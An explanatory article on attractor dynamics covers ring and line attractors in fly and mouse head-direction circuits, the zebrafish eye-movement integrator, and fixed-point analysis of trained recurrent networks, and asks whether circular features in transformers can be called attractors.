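# Can circular features in transformers be called attractors?

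## What do "attractor", "ring attractor" and "forward pass" mean?

An attractor is a set of states toward which a system moves whenever it starts close enough. The idea comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Neuroscientists use it to explain how a brain circuit can hold a value, such as the direction an animal is facing, after the input that set the value has gone. In their models, the activity patterns for all possible directions form a closed loop, which they call a ring attractor if the circuit's own wiring keeps its activity there. Transformers, the neural networks behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also contain closed loops. For example, the days of the week or the months of the year lie in order around a circle in the network's internal activity. The two kinds of loop look similar when plotted, but a brain circuit acts on its own activity all the time, while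 a transformer passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. It is therefore not obvious that the term "attractor" applies to both.

### States, rules and fixed points

A dynamical system is a set of variables and a rule for how they change over time. The system's state is the values of those variables at one moment. For a pendulum, the state is an angle and a speed. For a neural circuit, modellers usually use the firing rate of every neuron, so the state of a thousand-neuron circuit is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. This leaves out ion channels, transmitter levels and much else, but Khona and Fiete (2021) explain in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* that it is reasonable if the rates alone are enough to predict what the circuit does next.

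In continuous time, the rule is a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), which gives the speed and direction of change at every state x. In discrete time, it is an update, x(t+1) = F(x(t)), which the system applies repeatedly, each time to the previous result. A recurrent network is a neural network that works this way. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so f(x) = 0 in continuous time and F(x) = x in discrete time.

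An attractor, as Khona and Fiete define it, is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A fixed point need not be an attractor. For example, a pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point, but the slightest touch makes it fall. The definition also requires that no changing input enter from outside, because then the rule alone would no longer determine the motion. Real circuits never meet this condition exactly, so Khona and Fiete accept periods when the inputs are steady and do not favour one candidate state over another.

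Four types of attractor matter here.

| Type | The set of states | After a push off the set | After a push along the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point attractor | One stable fixed point | The state returns to the point | Does not apply |
| Line attractor | A continuous line of fixed points | The state returns to the line | The state stays at its new place |
| Ring attractor | A closed loop of fixed points | The state returns to the loop | The state stays at its new place |
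| Limit cycle | A closed loop around which the state keeps moving | The state returns to the loop | The state keeps moving, ahead of or behind its old schedule |

*Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* (Miller, 2016) illustrates a point attractor with a ball in a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts. A system with several such bowls can store one item from a list, with each bowl standing for a different item. To store a quantity that varies smoothly, the system needs a continuum of resting places, such as the bottom of a level trough. The ball rolls down the sides of the trough and stays wherever along the bottom it lands.

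Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, build a trough out of two neurons that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets with a plus sign replace any negative number by zero. Each neuron's activity decays (the first term), while a constant input of 1, minus the other neuron's activity, drives it up. If the two activities add up to 1, these effects cancel and neither activity changes. So (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) are fixed points, as is every pair on the line between them. If the network starts at (0.7, 0.5), which is off the line, the sum is 0.2 too large. This excess decays exponentially at rate 2, while the difference between the neurons, also 0.2, stays the same, so the network settles at (0.6, 0.4).

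Mathematicians describe this with eigenvalues, which give the rate at which a small displacement grows or shrinks in a particular direction. Here the eigenvalues are −2 across the line and 0 along it. The same pattern defines any continuous attractor, whether a line, ring or sheet. Ságodi and colleagues require every state on the attractor to be a fixed point, and displacements to shrink across the attractor but neither grow nor shrink along it.

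Different tasks call for different types of attractor. Eliasmith's *A Unified Approach to Building and Controlling Spiking Attractor Networks* links point, line, ring and plane attractors to eye control, working memory and head direction, and cyclic attractors to locomotion such as swimming.

### The same circle with and without movement

The difference between a ring attractor and a limit cycle is easiest to see in a system with two variables. Let r be the distance of the state from a centre and θ its angle around that centre, and let the rule be

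dr/dt = 1 − r

dθ/dt = 0

The distance r falls when it is above 1 and rises when it is below 1, and the angle never changes. Every point on the circle r = 1 is therefore a fixed point, and nearby states return to the circle, which makes it a ring attractor. Suppose something pushes the state out to r = 1.3 at an angle of 20 degrees. The distance then follows r(t) = 1 + 0.3e^(−t), which is about 1.110 after one time unit, 1.041 after two and 1.015 after three, while the angle stays at 20 degrees.

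By contrast, if a push along the circle moves the state from 20 degrees to 35, the state stays at 35, and nothing in the system indicates that it was ever at 20. The memory depends on this, since a circuit that pulled its state back to 20 degrees could not store 35. But it also means that errors along the ring accumulate. According to Khona and Fiete, random noise in a network of N neurons makes the stored value drift with a variance proportional to elapsed time divided by N, so larger networks drift less.

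Computers and artificial networks work in steps, so a discrete version is also useful. The update r ← r + 0.1(1 − r) replaces the first equation. Each step multiplies the gap between r and 1 by 0.9, so thirty steps bring r from 1.3 down to about 1.013. The angle doesn't change, so the multiplier along the circle is 1. An update that brings different states closer together is called a contraction, and this one contracts only in the radial direction.

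Suppose only the second equation changes, so that dθ/dt is a constant 30 degrees per time unit. The state that starts at r = 1.3 and 20 degrees still returns toward the circle on the same schedule, reaching r = 1.015 after three time units. By then it is at 110 degrees, and it keeps circling, completing a lap every twelve time units. No state on the circle is a fixed point any more, and the circle is now a limit cycle. Two states that start 15 degrees apart stay 15 degrees apart as they go round, so the phase difference, or how far one trajectory leads or lags the other, can store information. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) therefore propose limit cycles as an alternative form of memory in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*.

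Plotting a thousand states sampled from each system at random times would give the same circle for both. Measuring how quickly r recovers would not distinguish the systems either, because their radial equations are identical. To tell them apart, one has to leave the state undisturbed and watch whether its angle changes.

Many systems fall between holding every angle on a circle still and moving around it continuously. One example is dθ/dt = −0.01 sin 4θ, with angles in radians. It has eight fixed points on the circle, but only the four at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees attract nearby states. A state that starts at 20 degrees moves toward 0, at first by about half a degree per time unit. Over three time units, it moves so little that the angle would seem to be stored. After a few hundred, the only information left about the starting angle is which of the four attracting points the state approached.

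Almost any small change to the rule destroys a continuous attractor's continuum of fixed points, whereas stable single points and stable limit cycles survive small changes. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about persistent manifolds to show that if the original set was closed and attracted its neighbours strongly enough, a slightly deformed copy of it remains. Nearby states still flow to this copy, and movement along it is slow. They call the copy a "ghost" of the attractor. Under a strict reading of the definition, probably no biological circuit is a ring attractor. The workable reading compares the time scale of the drift with that of the circuit's function. Working memory lasts up to a few tens of seconds, so a drift that takes a thousand seconds makes no practical difference to it.

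### The head-direction circuit

Head-direction cells fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction in the horizontal plane. Each cell responds over a range of about 100 degrees centred on its own preferred direction (Barry and Burgess, 2014, *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*), and together the cells cover the full circle. When the animal moves to another room, the preferred directions may all rotate together, so two cells that fired at the same time before still do. We would expect this if connections among the cells fixed their preferred directions relative to one another, but not if each cell simply responded to what the animal sees.

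In the standard model, the cells sit around a ring in order of preferred direction. Cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, which keeps a group of neighbouring cells active, while broader inhibition silences the rest. This produces a single "bump" of activity whose position on the ring represents the heading. For mammals the ring is only a way of drawing the circuit, since neighbours on the ring need not be neighbours in the brain, but in the fruit fly the corresponding cells do tile a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body.

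The bump can persist without a visible landmark. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, imaged these cells in head-fixed flies walking on an air-supported ball in darkness. When a fly stopped, the bump could stay at one orientation for several seconds, and across all the stops they measured, the most common drift was close to zero.

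They model the circuit with N neurons, where neuron j has preferred direction θⱼ and receives a total input hⱼ. With their symbols slightly simplified, the rate equation is

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [J₀ + J₁ cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] φ(hₖ) + c

The sum runs over all neurons k in the ring, and the term in square brackets is the strength of the connection from neuron k to neuron j.

- The term −hⱼ is decay. On its own it would make hⱼ die away over a time set by τ.
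- J₁ cos(θⱼ − θₖ) is the tuned part of the connection, which Noorman and colleagues call local excitation. It is positive between neurons whose preferred directions differ by less than 90 degrees and negative beyond that. In a ring of six neurons with J₁ = 4, it is +4 from a neuron to itself, +2 to its neighbours, −2 to the next pair and −4 to the neuron opposite.
- J₀ is a negative number, the same for every pair of neurons. This broad inhibition stops the bump from spreading around the whole ring.
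- φ converts a neuron's input into its output: zero if the input is negative, and otherwise the input itself.
- v sin(θⱼ − θₖ) depends on v, the speed and direction of the animal's turning, and vanishes when the animal holds still.
- c is a constant drive to all neurons alike. It supplies energy but no information about direction.

With v = 0, the connection between two neurons depends only on the angle between them, and that symmetry produces the ring of fixed points. *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network* (Wang and Zhang, 2020) proves that, in an idealised ring with infinitely many neurons, rotating an equilibrium pattern of activity by any angle gives another equilibrium. One of the paper's cases can be checked by hand. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the cosine part of the connections has strength b. A cosine-shaped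 bump centred on 0 degrees switches on exactly the neurons within 90 degrees of 0. Averaging the connections from those active neurons gives the neuron at angle θ an input of (b/π) cos θ, so a bump of height b/π reproduces itself. The same calculation works for a bump centred on any other angle. When Wang and Zhang simulated 500 neurons with b = 3, starting from a bump at one tenth of its equilibrium height with small disturbances added, the activity grew into the equilibrium. The bump's height and shape correspond to r in the two-variable example, and its position corresponds to θ.

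The sine term moves the bump because adding a small sine to a cosine shifts the cosine sideways. For a small angle δ, cos(θ − ψ) + δ sin(θ − ψ) is approximately cos(θ − ψ − δ), which is the original curve shifted by δ. In the network, a bump centred on ψ sends an input proportional to v sin(θⱼ − ψ) through the sine-shaped connections. This input excites the neurons just ahead of the bump and inhibits those just behind it, so the bump moves forward, faster if v is larger. When the turn ends, v returns to zero and the bump stops. Its position is therefore the sum of all the turning so far, or the integral of the velocity. For example, a turn of 30 degrees per second for three seconds moves the bump by 90 degrees.

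Neurons cannot rewrite their connections each time the head turns, so a biological circuit needs another way to move the bump. Khona and Fiete describe a copy-and-offset design, which uses duplicate rings with slightly lopsided connections. On its own, one copy would move the bump steadily clockwise, making it a limit cycle, and another would move it anticlockwise. When the two are coupled and equally active, their effects cancel and the bump stays still. A velocity signal that excites one copy more than the other moves the bump in that copy's direction. The fly has cells that fit this design, and *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* traces how velocity signals reach the compass neurons through them and keep the bump aligned with the fly's heading in darkness.

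The mechanism reduces to a model much like the two-variable example. Zhao and Park (2020), in *Variational Online Learning of Neural Dynamics*, simulate a ring attractor with the same equation for r and the angle equation τ dφ/dt = I, where I is the input. Without input, the angle does not change. A constant input keeps it rotating, but this does not make the circuit a limit cycle, because the rotation stops when the input does.

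The full network is fragile in the same way as the previous example. Noorman and colleagues calculate that a ring of six neurons holds a bump at every angle only when the local excitation is exactly 2.4, 4 or 12. When they tried 3 and 6, the bump slid to one of a few orientations once the input stopped. Ságodi and colleagues added small random numbers to the connection strengths in a six-neuron version of this model, and the continuum broke up into between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points.

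### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often has thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token's position has one running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector.

A layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over the available positions, according to how well a "query" vector at the one matches a "key" vector at the others, and then adds in a weighted mixture of what those positions contain. In a language model that writes text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The second component, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position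 separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer numbered ℓ as follows, with a rescaling step left out:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP_ℓ(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. So the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers so far have added.

A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers in order. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. To write a sentence, the surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass.

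Written this way, a layer looks much like one step of a dynamical system. The update r ← r + 0.1(1 − r) also adds a correction to a running value. But each layer in a standard transformer has its own weights, which is why Attn and MLP have subscripts. A recurrent network computes F(F(F(x))) and can keep applying the same F any number of times, while a three-layer transformer computes F₃(F₂(F₁(x))) and has no further steps to apply.

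Researchers look in the residual stream for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activity. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the property and that changing the activation change the network's behaviour accordingly. Many features are directions in the space of possible vectors, and moving the vector along such a direction strengthens the property. For example, researchers have found a direction for refusal, and moving the vector along it can make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Other features are manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces within the larger space. A circular feature is a curve that closes on itself. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around it, neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart, and Sunday would be next to Monday.

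Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained to rebuild a model's activity vectors as sums of directions. It has a long list of directions to choose from but may use only a few for any one vector, which tends to make each direction correspond to something a person can recognise. A circle lies in a plane, so no single direction can trace it out. To find circles with this tool, researchers must look for groups of directions that belong together.

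All of these methods show where vectors lie, so they can establish that the vectors for the seven weekdays lie on a loop, and in what order. The head-direction bump also lies on a loop, but when neuroscientists call that loop an attractor, they also mean that the circuit brings a displaced state back to it and then, with no further input, holds the state where it landed. Position alone is weak evidence for either behavior because, as Khona and Fiete warn, a purely feedforward projection can also confine activity to a few dimensions. "Attractor" is a claim about how states move, so applying the term to a transformer raises the question of what would move them.

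## What evidence shows that a brain circuit is a ring or line attractor?

To call a brain circuit a ring or line attractor, neuroscientists need evidence about what keeps its activity on the loop or line. Khona and Fiete give five predictions to test against such evidence.

1. The circuit's states lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than the circuit has neurons. For head direction, the set is a loop.
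2. After a perturbation, the state quickly flows back to that set.
3. The set stays the same over time and across conditions, including sleep. It also survives the removal of "tuned" input, which is input that favours some states on the set over others.
4. In a circuit that integrates, equal changes in the outside variable take up equal lengths of the set, a property known as isometry. A turn of 10 degrees should move the state equally far round the loop wherever it starts, because the same velocity signal must have the same effect everywhere.
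5. The anatomy matches the model, for example in the symmetry of the connections.

The fifth is supporting evidence only, since the neurons of a ring attractor need not form a ring in the tissue.

### Why a thin set of states is not enough

Khona and Fiete warn that the first two predictions are necessary but not sufficient, because a circuit can meet them without being an attractor.

One reason is that the thin set may come from the inputs. If an animal's behaviour and the signals reaching a circuit vary in only one way, the circuit's activity may also vary in only one way, whatever its wiring. Pellegrino and Chadwick, in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, prove a bound on the dimensions of activity in systems that follow a differential equation. If the system always starts in the same state and its possible inputs form an m-dimensional set, its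 states lie on a set of at most m + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra dimension. Constant inputs that differ only in angle form a loop, so m = 1. If the network settles into a different steady state for each angle, and these states vary smoothly with the angle, they form a loop too. This loop comes from the inputs, although the network's weights can stretch or bend it.

The other reason is that a purely feedforward projection can erase perturbations. Take a region of 1,000 neurons that have no connections with one another. They receive the heading θ from an upstream region, and the activity of neuron j follows

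τ dxⱼ/dt = −xⱼ + aⱼ cos θ + bⱼ sin θ

where aⱼ and bⱼ are fixed connection strengths. At a steady heading, xⱼ settles at aⱼ cos θ + bⱼ sin θ. As θ goes through a full turn, the thousand activities trace a closed loop, which meets the first prediction. Now suppose an experimenter disturbs the neurons while the heading stays at 20 degrees. The disturbance decays as e^(−t/τ), so if τ is 20 milliseconds, only 5% of it is left after 60 milliseconds. That meets the second prediction, although no neuron in the region influences any other.

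A ring attractor would differ from the feedforward region in two ways. If the disturbance replaces the pattern for 20 degrees with the pattern for 35, a ring attractor would stay at 35, whereas the feedforward region goes back to 20 because its input still specifies 20. If the input stops, a ring attractor keeps its bump of activity, whereas the feedforward region stops firing and its loop disappears.

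This is why Khona and Fiete call invariance the "essential, defining prediction" of attractor dynamics. But invariance doesn't show where the attractor is, because a region that copies its activity from an attractor elsewhere would be invariant too. To find the attractor, they suggest pushing a region's state along the set of stable states and then removing the push. If the new state persists, the region either helps to generate the dynamics or lies upstream of the circuit that does.

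Error correction alone does not require recurrence either. Khona and Fiete accept that a feedforward computation of only a few steps can reduce errors, and can even retrieve a stored pattern from part of it, but they consider recurrent attractor dynamics indispensable for persistent activity and integration. A single neuron usually integrates its input over 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a continuous attractor can do so over roughly 1 to 100 seconds. Once the input ends, a feedforward chain holds a value only until the signal reaches the last step.

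### The mouse's ring during sleep

Sleep nearly meets the condition for the third prediction, because a sleeping mouse neither sees landmarks nor turns its head. Researchers recorded cells in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a deep brain region with many head-direction cells, while mice foraged in an open arena and while they slept. They divided the recordings into slices of about a tenth of a second and treated each slice as a point with one coordinate per cell. The waking points formed a ring, and the points from rapid eye movement (REM) sleep formed nearly the same ring. Khona and Fiete count this as support for the first and third predictions. They also consider the fourth met, because equal distances along the ring corresponded to equal changes in the measured head direction.

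*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also found a one-dimensional ring, during both waking and REM sleep, in published recordings from the same nucleus and from the postsubiculum, a cortical area. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* recovered a ring from postsubiculum cells too, and used each activity state's position on the ring as a "virtual" heading. In waking mice, the cells' tuning to the virtual heading matched their tuning to the real one.

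The evidence for the second prediction is weaker because the researchers only observed moments when the activity of the mice's cells happened to lie off the ring, rather than pushing it off themselves. On average, the activity then moved toward the ring, whereas activity already on the ring showed little net motion. Khona and Fiete treat these departures as natural perturbations, but some of the return could be a statistical effect. Spike counts are noisy, so if one reading lands far from the ring by chance, the next will usually lie closer, whether or not a circuit corrects it.

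REM sleep also shows that a circuit can keep its ring without holding a fixed position on it, because the virtual heading drifts. In three mice, the typical displacement after one second was between about 40 and 65 degrees, far more than independent noise in each neuron produces in a comparable model. A fluctuating turning signal would explain this drift, since it moves the bump around the ring without distorting it. The REM recordings are therefore good evidence that the ring does not depend on landmarks, but they do not show that the circuit stores a heading.

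The ring also changes with brain state. In non-REM sleep, it grows and shrinks as the overall firing rate rises and falls, so the activity states spread over a cone. The angle around the cone still corresponds to a heading. A model ring attractor reproduces the cone if its uniform drive, the term c in the ring equation above, fluctuates strongly.

This evidence does not show how the neurons are connected. In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) note that researchers have not found strong recurrent connections between head-direction cells in rodents, although the standard model relies on them. Structured inhibition between head-direction cells and the cells that signal turning could produce the same ring. They conclude that a manifold does not determine which circuit produces it, and that the mechanism in rodents is still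 unknown.

### Overwriting the fly's compass

In flies, experimenters can move the bump with a laser. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used flies whose compass neurons glowed when active and became active under laser light. They held each fly in place under a microscope while it flapped its wings, and aimed the laser at one part of the ring. A new bump formed there, and the old one faded away. When the laser went off, the new bump settled at the height of a natural one, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

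The experiment tests both parts of the definition. The bump's height returned to normal, like r in the two-variable example, while its position kept the imposed value, like θ. If the bump were a feedforward copy of a heading computed upstream, it would have gone back to the old direction. The compass neurons are therefore part of the attractor or upstream of it by Khona and Fiete's test for location, and Kim and colleagues conclude that they are an important component.

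They also tested whether the artificial bump had suppressed the old one only indirectly, by blocking sensory input to the rest of the ring. They lit two places at once, keeping the laser at a fixed power on one and raising it on the other. Above some threshold, the second bump always suppressed the first, which is consistent with the neurons inhibiting one another. A simple winner-take-all circuit, in which groups of neurons compete until only one stays active, would also allow only one bump, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear at a distant place. In the flies, the bump drifted gradually around the ring.

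In darkness, however, the bump seldom followed the turns of these flying flies, which fits a ring attractor less well. Kim and colleagues suspect that holding a fly in place deprives it of feedback from its halteres, small organs that sense rotation. In flies walking on a ball, Noorman and colleagues found that the bump could follow turns accurately in the dark.

The fly also provides anatomical evidence that is lacking in rodents, because researchers have used electron microscopy to trace its connections neuron by neuron. According to Langdon and colleagues, compass neurons excite their neighbours, and the cells that signal turning connect back to the ring with the asymmetry that theorists had proposed more than 20 years earlier. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes this asymmetry. Turning cells on the left side of a structure called the protocerebral bridge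 project to places on the ring clockwise of the matching compass cells, and those on the right side project anticlockwise.

The fly evidence does not yet confirm the first prediction. Khona and Fiete point out that nobody has established how many dimensions the fly circuit's activity has, and that the circuit may also help the fly track its position in two dimensions. The neurons form a physical ring, but that does not guarantee that their activity encodes only an angle.

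### The eye-movement integrator

The best-studied line attractor is the oculomotor integrator, a circuit that holds the eyes at a horizontal angle. A brief burst of activity triggers a quick eye movement, and the integrator turns this burst into steady firing that keeps the eye muscles at the right tension. Each angle has its own level of firing, so the states form a line.

Khona and Fiete review several kinds of evidence. The steady firing continues in the dark, when the animal has no visual feedback to correct its gaze. The command pulse pushes the activity slightly off the line, and the activity quickly decays back. A single neuron injected with a pulse of current does not keep firing afterwards, whereas drugs that block synapses make the whole circuit leak. This suggests that the memory depends on the network rather than on individual cells. Experimenters can also strengthen or weaken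 the circuit's feedback by training the animal in artificial surroundings that make its gaze appear to slip.

The wiring of the larval zebrafish brain also matches what line-attractor models predict. The reconstruction that Khona and Fiete cite shows excitation within each side of the brain and mainly inhibition between the sides. *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior* (Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues, 2024) mapped the connections of the larval brainstem more broadly and found that the eye-movement module contains two cycles of three blocks each, the kind of loop that recurrent feedback needs.

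But several circuits could produce the same line. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) describes the state by two numbers, the activity of the left and right populations. In normal eye movements one rises as the other falls, so the data cover only a line in this plane. The paper's models all produce this line, but they differ in how strongly each side excites itself and inhibits the other, so they also differ in how the state moves elsewhere in the plane. In one model the two sides do not interact, and every point in the plane is stable. Its activity would still stay on the line if the command bursts always put it there. This is an example of the warning about inputs, because the recordings would show a line even though the circuit does not attract activity to it.

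To choose between the models, Gonçalves and colleagues used light to inhibit or excite one side of the integrator in zebrafish and measured where the eyes went. Inhibition moved the eyes toward the centre when they pointed to the inhibited side, and the change persisted. Excitation also moved them toward the centre, but only when they pointed to the side opposite the excited one. In the only model that explained all the data, each side excites itself strongly, the two sides interact weakly, and the stable states still form a line. This inference depends on synaptic currents saturating, which nobody had yet observed in this circuit.

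### How exact does the attractor have to be?

Changing the parameters of these eye-movement models by as little as 1% disrupts the line attractor, Gonçalves and colleagues report. The two-neuron network introduced earlier shows why. Let w be the strength with which each neuron inhibits the other, which was 1 in the original, and let D be the difference between their activities. While both neurons are active,

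dD/dt = (w − 1)D

The network has a line of fixed points only if w is exactly 1. D then never changes, so the network can store any value of D. If w is 0.99, D shrinks at a rate of 0.01 until both neurons are equally active. If w is 1.01, D grows until one neuron silences the other.

Time here is measured in units of the neuron's decay time. If that is 100 milliseconds, an error of 1% gives a memory that fades over about 10 seconds, and a memory of 100 seconds requires an error of no more than 0.1%. Synapses fluctuate spontaneously, and learning keeps changing them, so Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge serious doubts about whether an attractor this sensitive to error can describe biology.

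They defend the term in an approximate sense, and show that the speed of drift indicates how far a circuit is from an exact continuous attractor. Suppose nearby states flow quickly to a closed set, and the state never moves along that set faster than some speed η. Then a change to the rule no larger than η would make the set an exact continuous attractor. In the earlier example dθ/dt = −0.01 sin 4θ, the angle never changes by more than 0.01 radians per time unit, so adding a correction of at most 0.01 would make every point on the circle a fixed point.

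Small circuits seemed the hardest to defend as ring attractors because theorists had assumed that only a large network could come close to a continuum. If a ring has only a few resting places, the bump should slide to preferred orientations when the fly stops, fail to follow slow turns, and move at an uneven speed during faster ones. Noorman and colleagues looked for these three effects, and several of their flies showed no apparent sign of any. They explain this with a model in which a ring of N neurons is exactly continuous at N − 3 strengths of local excitation, such as the three values given earlier for six neurons. A small ring is, however, more sensitive than a large one to noise and to small errors in tuning. The evidence for a stationary bump covers only seconds, so it does not rule out drift over minutes.

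Neuroscientists also don't strictly require that an attractor receive no changing input from outside. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, still call a circuit an attractor when landmarks, boundaries and changes of context influence it. They judge the effect of an influence by whether the population's activity keeps its overall pattern as it shifts. If a landmark shifts the bump of activity without changing its shape, the activity has moved along the ring, but if the bump flattens, the activity has left the ring. A feedforward copy of an upstream bump would also shift without changing shape, so this test is useful only when other evidence has shown that the circuit sustains its own activity.

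## How does fixed-point analysis find an attractor in a trained recurrent network?

Researchers can write down a trained recurrent network's update rule exactly, set its state to any value and run it without noise, none of which is possible with a brain. But the weights alone don't reveal how the network does its task, because training rewards the right output without specifying a mechanism. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed finding the mechanism by looking for states at which the network stops or nearly stops changing, and then working out how its state moves around them.

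### Searching for states that stay put

One step of the network is h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where h is the state, x is the input, and F is the update that the trained weights define. In ordinary use, the input changes from step to step and keeps changing the state. The analysis therefore holds x constant, so that the next state depends only on the current one, as the definition of an attractor requires.

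A computer then looks for values of h that make this quantity as small as possible:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector, so q is half the squared distance the state would move in one step. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, using the rate of change dh/dt in place of F(h, x) − h, but the same search works for networks that update in steps.

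The search starts from some state, adjusts it slightly in a direction that lowers q, and repeats until q stops falling. It changes only the state and leaves the weights alone. Its path is also not one that the network itself would follow, which is an advantage, because running the network forward leads only to fixed points that attract. It would miss a saddle, a fixed point that draws states in along some directions and drives them away along others. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with the system

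dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

which has attracting fixed points at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). Trajectories that approach the saddle usually veer off toward one of the attractors, but a search that starts from a point on such a trajectory can settle on the saddle itself.

A search can also get stuck where q is lower than at all neighbouring states but not zero. Researchers therefore repeat the search from many starting states, usually ones the network passes through during its task. They may still miss some fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes a method guaranteed to find them all, but only for a special class of networks. A different approximate search failed to find all 17 fixed points of a 128-unit network in that class.

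Sussillo and Barak's first large example was a network of 1,000 neurons trained to store three bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three input lines set the bits, and the network had to continuously output the value of the last pulse on each line. Searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, making them point attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. As the researchers increased the strength of a pulse, it brought the state closer to a saddle, until the pulse was strong enough to move the state past the saddle to a different attractor.

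The input was zero for that search because the pulses are brief and the memory has to last between them. Another of their networks had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a steady input. For this network, the researchers held the input at its actual value during the search, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it. Each frequency had a fixed point in the middle of its oscillation, and the state circled around it. Fixed-point analysis can thus distinguish a limit cycle from a ring attractor, whose fixed points lie on the loop itself. The choice of input depends on the task. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), for example, a fixation signal stays on while the network holds a stimulus in memory, so the search keeps it on too.

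### Fixed points and slow points

A numerical search rarely brings q to exactly zero, so researchers choose a cut-off. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a point as fixed only if q is below 10⁻¹⁰. Sussillo and Barak accepted values up to 10⁻⁴ when they wanted to include slow points, where the network moves very little but does not stop.

The one-variable update h ← h + h² + 0.001 shows the difference. It has no fixed point, since h² + 0.001 is never zero. But at h = 0 the state moves by only 0.001 per step, so q is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the looser cut-off but above the stricter one. For a task that lasts ten steps, 0 is practically a fixed point, because a state that starts there reaches only about 0.02 after twenty steps. It passes 1 after about fifty.

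One reason Sussillo and Barak give for studying slow points is that few realistic tasks need unlimited memory. They trained a network of 100 neurons to report the average of the last two input pulses, which required it to store two numbers. An ideal design would use a plane of fixed points, but the trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. The state drifted visibly along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but it drifted very little over the 30 seconds or so of a normal trial.

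Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* that neither running a network for longer nor minimising its speed numerically reliably distinguishes a slow point from a fixed one. They could tell the two apart in networks simple enough for a single variable to describe the dynamics, because a formula then gives the speed at every point. These networks learned to add two remembered numbers using an approximate line attractor, along which the speed was tiny but not zero. In larger networks, they also found slow regions that did not attract nearby states, so a list of slow points is not by itself evidence of an attractor.

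### The Jacobian, its eigenvalues and time constants

Researchers replace the network near a fixed point h* with a linear approximation to learn how nearby states change. If δ is a small displacement from h*, the displacement one step later is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a square table of numbers. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ, which measures how strongly unit i at the next step responds to a small change in unit j now.

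The network of two mutually inhibiting neurons from earlier makes a small example. In steps of 0.1 time units, and while both neurons are active, its update is

x₁ ← x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₁ − x₂)

x₂ ← x₂ + 0.1(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The rows of its Jacobian J are (0.9, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.9). A displacement of (0.1, 0.1), perpendicular to the line of fixed points, becomes (0.08, 0.08) after one step. A displacement of (0.1, −0.1), along the line, stays the same. J only rescales displacements in these two directions, so they are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0.8 and 1. A direction with no growth or decay has eigenvalue 1 in discrete time, rather than 0 as in continuous time, because each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue.

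Displacements along an eigenvector shrink if its eigenvalue λ has a magnitude less than 1 and grow if the magnitude is greater than 1. If λ is complex, the displacement also rotates. Researchers plot the eigenvalues in the complex plane, where the stable ones fall inside the unit circle, which has radius 1.

After t steps, the size of a displacement along one eigenvector is |λ|ᵗ times what it was. Setting this equal to the usual formula for exponential decay, e^(−t/τ), gives the time constant:

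τ = 1/|ln|λ||

The time constant τ is the number of steps after which about 37% of the displacement remains. For λ = 0.99, ln λ is −0.01005, so τ is about 99.5 steps. For λ = 0.5, ln λ is −0.693, so τ is about 1.4 steps, and about a thousandth of the displacement remains after ten steps. When λ is close to 1, small differences in it change τ a great deal. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 1,000 steps, ten times that of 0.99.

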